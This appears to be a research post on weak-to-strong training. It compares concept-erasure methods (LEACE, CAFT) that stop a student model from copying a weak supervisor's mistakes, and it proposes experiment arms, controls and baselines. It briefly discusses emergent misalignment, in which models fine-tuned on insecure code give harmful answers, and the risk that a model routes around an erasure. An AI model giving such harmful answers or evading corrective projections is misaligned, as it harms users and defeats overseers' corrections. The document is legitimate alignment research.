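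Lamparth and colleagues prove that no evaluation on a fixed set of replies can rule this out, even with perfect knowledge of which replies are good. Four starting models can look identical on that set but turn out differently after training, with results ranging from a clean success to a worse model. Telling these cases apart requires training a model with the correction and measuring its behaviour, including biases we didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues also retested the projection by Fein and colleagues, using the corrected reward to select the best of many replies. The projection kept its benefit on four of the five reward models.

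That experiment changed a reward rather than erasing anything from a student, but training on a weak supervisor's labels puts similar pressure on the student. The labels still contain the supervisor's mistakes, so if we erase length, any other cue that predicts those mistakes still helps the student fit the labels. We would need to check the trained student for other biases as well as confirm that length is gone.

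Unlike looking for disagreement, naming a bias can catch errors that every supervisor makes. If all of them prefer long answers, they will agree with one another, but a person can still notice the preference and erase it. Naming a bias misses errors nobody has thought of, including most of those caused by a supervisor's lack of knowledge. A poor understanding of organic chemistry, for example, isn't a cue we can add to or remove from an answer.

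### Directions chosen by inspection

Examining the student's activations may let us find biases we wouldn't have thought to name. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes one way to do this, CAFT. The researchers break the activations into directions with either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. They read the texts that activate each direction most strongly, decide which directions represent something the model shouldn't learn from, and project those out throughout fine-tuning. They don't change the training data or use examples of the unwanted behaviour from the test setting.

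They first tested it on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some of the directions they removed were active on text about crime, violence or secrets. Misaligned answers became about ten times rarer, and the models could still write insecure code. The reduction was 18-fold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6-fold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Training on fewer examples of insecure code didn't balance reducing misaligned answers and keeping the coding ability as well, and removing random directions or the strongest ones worked less well than removing the ones the researchers chose.

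The other two tasks are closer to weak supervision, because a misleading cue matched the correct answer in every training example. In one, the model had to choose a grammatically correct pronoun, but the correct pronoun always matched the gender stereotype for the person's profession. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions with the same correct option, and the model was supposed to learn to answer only one of them. The researchers reversed the cue at test time. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning followed the cue in the pronoun task and in most versions of the two-question task. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases.

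CAFT failed when the researchers couldn't separate the unwanted concept from the wanted one. In one version of the two-question task, which paired a question about subject-verb agreement with one about pronouns, they had trouble finding directions that belonged to only one of the questions. Choosing directions also takes a lot of manual work, and language models can do some of it, but not yet as well as people. The model being trained may also find a way around the projection, or learn a different unwanted behaviour that nobody looked for.

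In the pronoun and two-question tasks, the intended answer agreed with every training label, so once CAFT removed the cue, the model could fit its training data perfectly by giving the intended answer. A student trained by a weak supervisor can't do this, because some of its labels are wrong. CAFT's results are therefore encouraging evidence that people can find harmful directions, but less encouraging evidence that removing them would be enough under weak supervision.

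A person inspecting the activations could find an error that every supervisor shares if they recognise it as an error. They plausibly would if the cue is a pasture behind a cow. They are less likely to if the supervisors are people and the error is a widespread misconception, because the inspector may believe it too, take that direction for knowledge and leave it in place.

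## How could the four choices be tested against each other?

No published experiment appears to compare the supervisor's identity, labels, activations and predicted errors as erasure targets in weak-to-strong training. The closest studies test other changes. *Trust Functions* filters the weak labels. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) reduces the bias a student inherits by having the teacher estimate the errors in the student's predictions rather than produce labels. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), LEACE reliably made features harder for a model to learn, while all the quadratic erasers, which target a wider class of classifiers, sometimes backfired. This result supports using LEACE in a first comparison, but doesn't show which concept to erase.

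Someone would therefore have to run the comparison, and the original OpenAI study already contains much of what it needs.

### Supervisors with simulated errors

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues replaced the usual weak model with artificial supervisors whose mistakes they controlled. The supervisors and the student were all linear classifiers on the frozen activations of a mid-sized model on SciQ. Each supervisor could use only the first k activations, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors learned from 10,000 gold-labelled items and then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

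The students barely improved on these supervisors, and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. The team then randomly flipped gold labels to match the supervisors' accuracy, and students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels were. In a mixed test, the team randomly flipped some of the answers from the supervisor that used 300 activations. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, because it filtered out the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones.

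They also created several sets of labels by flipping gold labels to match a real weak model's error rate. In each set, they flipped either random items, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the items a gold-trained strong model was least sure about, or the ones it was most confidently right about. Students' results varied widely across these equally accurate sets. Students learned the errors on long prompts much faster than a real weak model's errors, but they often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random.

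In the most extreme test, the team made copying trivial by adding to every prompt a sentence that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks.

Work outside weak-to-strong training also suggests that a supervisor's error rate alone does not predict the harm. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model's own biased labels hurt it more than random labels of similar accuracy. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, labelled medical images with a pretrained model and compared its mistakes with random flips at the same rate. The model's mistakes lowered students' AUROC by 0.09 to 0.11 more than random flips did on tissue slides, and by 0.08 to 0.20 more on skin lesions. On chest X-rays with 15 categories, however, students'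 AUROC was 0.03 to 0.04 higher with the model's labels than with random flips, because a rough judgement of normal or abnormal still gives some information about each disease. The labelling model was larger than the students, so this is only an analogue of weak-to-strong training.

### Errors made to order

Simulated errors suit this test because we know every mistake and can choose its pattern. But the obvious way of making them can leave the student with no bias to erase. Suppose we flip the labels of the longest 20% of items, and the student's representation holds only the right answer and the item's length. To copy the supervisor, a linear head would have to give the right answer on short items and the opposite on long ones, which it can't do with those two numbers. It learns the right answer instead and scores 100% without any erasure.

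A better simulated supervisor uses a shortcut that a linear head can copy. The table assumes 1,000 items, that the correct answer is yes for half of them, and that length is unrelated to the answer.

| Error pattern | Supervisor's rule | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Yes to the longest 200, no to the shortest 200, otherwise correct | 100 false yeses, 100 false noes |
| One-sided | Yes to the longest 400, otherwise correct | 200 false yeses |
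| Shared | Two supervisors follow the same rule | The same 200 for both |

If the representation records which length group an item belongs to, a linear head trained with squared loss on the even or one-sided labels copies all 200 mistakes and scores 80%. We could give one supervisor a different cue, such as the number of commas, so that it makes errors the others don't.

These rules have no activations to erase, so for that arm we could use the linear supervisors from the SciQ experiment and treat their inputs as activations. We could also fine-tune a small model on a rule's answers and use it as the supervisor, but we would then have to check its actual mistakes against the gold labels.

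### Arms and controls

The simplest test would use one dataset and train a linear head on one student's frozen activations. LEACE's guarantee applies directly to that student, and training takes little compute. Burns and colleagues found that linear heads showed the same broad trends as fine-tuned students, although fine-tuning gave better results. Their linear heads also left room for improvement. When AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised a linear head on a much better pretrained vision model, the head scored 64.2%. AlexNet itself scored 56.6%, and a head trained on gold labels scored 74.9%, so the PGR was 0.42.

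All versions of the student would train on the same weak labels and differ only in what we erase:

| Erased from the student | What the arm needs or checks |
|---|---|
| Supervisor's identity | Two supervisors that label different kinds of items |
| Weak label | Nothing beyond the training data |
| Supervisor's activations | Access to the supervisor's internals |
| Predicted signed error | Gold labels for training the predictor |
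| Nothing | Shows how much the student copies by default |
| Random directions | Checks whether removing any direction would have the same effect |
| True signed error | Shows the best a perfect predictor could do |

We can run the last arm only because we introduced the errors ourselves. It should erase the signed error, since linearly erasing the unsigned error changes nothing when the errors are even. If erasing the true signed error helps but erasing the predicted one doesn't, the problem is the predictor. If neither helps, training a better predictor is unlikely to help.

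*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) used the random control on 472 pairs of a concept and a model, comparing removal of the concept's direction with removal of each of 10 random directions. Removing the concept's direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, while removing the random directions had almost no effect. But this control is a weak test, because one random direction out of thousands carries very little information. We should add a stricter control that removes a direction with as much variance as the one the eraser removed.

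### Matching the strength of the erasures

LEACE can hide a concept by removing a single direction. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a linear probe could explain 90% of the variance in a measure of galaxies' spatial extent before one direction was removed, and a newly trained probe could explain none of it afterward. Erasing a small language model's activations can remove a thousand directions or more. A difference in the students' scores might then reflect the number of directions removed rather than the choice of concept.

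We could run the activations arm twice. The first run would remove only the direction that the two models share most strongly, which the method by Tello Ayala and colleagues can find. The second would remove every direction LEACE requires, and we would also remove random directions in the other arms until each arm had lost the same number.

Another way is to match the arms on how much information about supervisor error remains after erasure. For each arm, we could train a new classifier of the same kind on the edited representation and the gold label, and see how well it predicts supervisor error. Probing each arm for its own erased concept wouldn't give comparable results, because the concepts differ. For example, a representation that contains no information about the supervisor's identity may still contain enough to predict exactly where the supervisor errs. If two arms leave error equally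 predictable, the better target is the one that preserves more accuracy.

A later test with full fine-tuning would need more care, because training can move the erased information into directions that the eraser doesn't touch. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) addresses this by refitting LEACE every five epochs. We would also need to measure predictability after training.

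### The same gold labels for everyone

If the error predictor gets 200 gold labels, every other arm should get 200 too. The other arms could use the labels to train the student directly or to choose when to stop.

We also need a student trained on the gold labels alone, because weak labels can become harmful once there are enough gold ones. Xu and colleagues found that this happened at about 100 gold labels for tissue slides, 20 to 50 for skin lesions and 250 to 500 for chest X-rays. Beyond those points, adding weak labels reduced AUROC by as much as 0.10, 0.14 and 0.08, respectively. With 200 gold labels, weak labels would still have helped on the X-rays but done harm on the other two tasks. Testing with only one number of gold labels could therefore be misleading, so we should try several.

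The final scoring needs its own gold labels, because unlabelled data can't show whether a student has improved on its supervisor. Li and Cai give an example with two possible worlds, where any method that judges improvement without gold labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

### Lost knowledge or less imitation?

PGR should be the main measure, but it can make training look more useful than it was. In one experiment in *Trust Functions*, the supervisor scored 52.6% on multiple-choice questions. The student scored 79.4% before any training, 86.0% after training on weak labels and 87.0% after training on gold ones. Training on weak labels gave a PGR of 0.97, but the untrained student would already have had a PGR of 0.78. *Trust Functions* avoids this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score. By that measure, weak labels produced 87% of the improvement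 that gold labels did. We should therefore report the untrained student's score as well.

PGR also can't show why an erasure helped or failed. To find out, we can measure how often the student agrees with the supervisor on items the supervisor got right and, separately, on items it got wrong. The invented numbers below assume 1,000 yes/no items, a supervisor that is right on 800 of them, and a gold-trained student that scores 90%.

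| Student (invented results) | Agrees where supervisor is right | Agrees where supervisor is wrong | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 95% | 70% | 82% | 0.2 |
| Erasure A | 95% | 50% | 86% | 0.6 |
| Erasure B | 85% | 30% | 82% | 0.2 |
| Erasure C | 90% | 70% | 78% | −0.2 |

Erasure A reduces imitation without losing any correct answers overall. Erasure B corrects 80 of the supervisor's mistakes but loses 80 answers that the student previously got right. Its accuracy is therefore the same as with no erasure, and PGR alone can't distinguish the two. Erasure C only destroys knowledge. A gentler version of B might be worth trying, but C probably isn't worth pursuing.

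An erasure that made the student less reliable would also reduce its agreement with the supervisor's mistakes. But if we reversed one in nine of the unerased student's answers at random, agreement would fall to 85% where the supervisor is right and only to 66% where it is wrong, so the drop to 30% under erasure B must have another cause. We shouldn't expect agreement with mistakes to reach zero, though, because a student trained on gold labels will make some of the same mistakes without seeing the supervisor's labels.

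### The baselines to beat

An erasure would have to do better than plain training on weak labels, and also better than the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues introduced. This method needs no gold labels and no eraser. It trains the student on a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's answer

The weight α is often 0.5. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 but the student currently answers "yes", the target is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. This is above 0.5, so the student can keep its answer instead of being pushed towards "no".

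With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on items the supervisor got wrong, which is what we would want an erasure to do. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training.

EleutherAI found a much weaker effect with its smaller models. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 75, but the average gain wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.135). A test that also ranked the differences by size gave p = 0.079, which implies that the differences tended to be larger on the five datasets where plain training did better. EleutherAI notes that the original study also saw little benefit at roughly these model sizes.

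Lang and colleagues provide a newer comparison. The table shows PGR as a percentage. They also tested the reverse KL loss, which swaps the student's and supervisor's probabilities in a standard measure of how far apart they are.

| Supervisor | Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Plain | 46.0 | 3.9 | 21.4 |
| GPT-2 | Confidence loss | 61.0 | −10.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 | Reverse KL | 48.1 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
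| Qwen 1.8B | Plain | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen 1.8B | Confidence loss | 59.4 | 32.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen 1.8B | Reverse KL | 50.0 | 33.7 | 31.4 |

The confidence loss beat plain training in four of the six cases, but on BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor it made the student worse than its supervisor. Reverse KL beat plain training in all six, although some of its gains were small, so it would be a sensible third baseline.

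The student's confidence may also be a poor guide when errors come from a spurious cue. Liu and colleagues trained a supervisor on data with few minority-group examples and had it label a balanced set. The items on which the student was most confident came almost entirely from the majority group, where the supervisor was already right nearly always.

Erasure has the most room to improve on the confidence loss when copying is easy. When Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt, the confidence loss averaged a PGR of only 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108. That setting would be a good early test because the student is sure to have the supervisor's answer and both baselines are close to zero.

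Success there might not carry over to other data. Wen and colleagues tested two methods on maths and coding that AI agents had developed on chat preferences. One worked on both, but the other failed on coding, where the student's untrained predictions were much weaker. We should therefore choose each eraser's settings on one dataset and test it on others. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) offers suitable datasets, built so that a feature unrelated to the truth stands out. That feature made every prompting and probing method tested on them do worse, and combining several predictors only partly helped.
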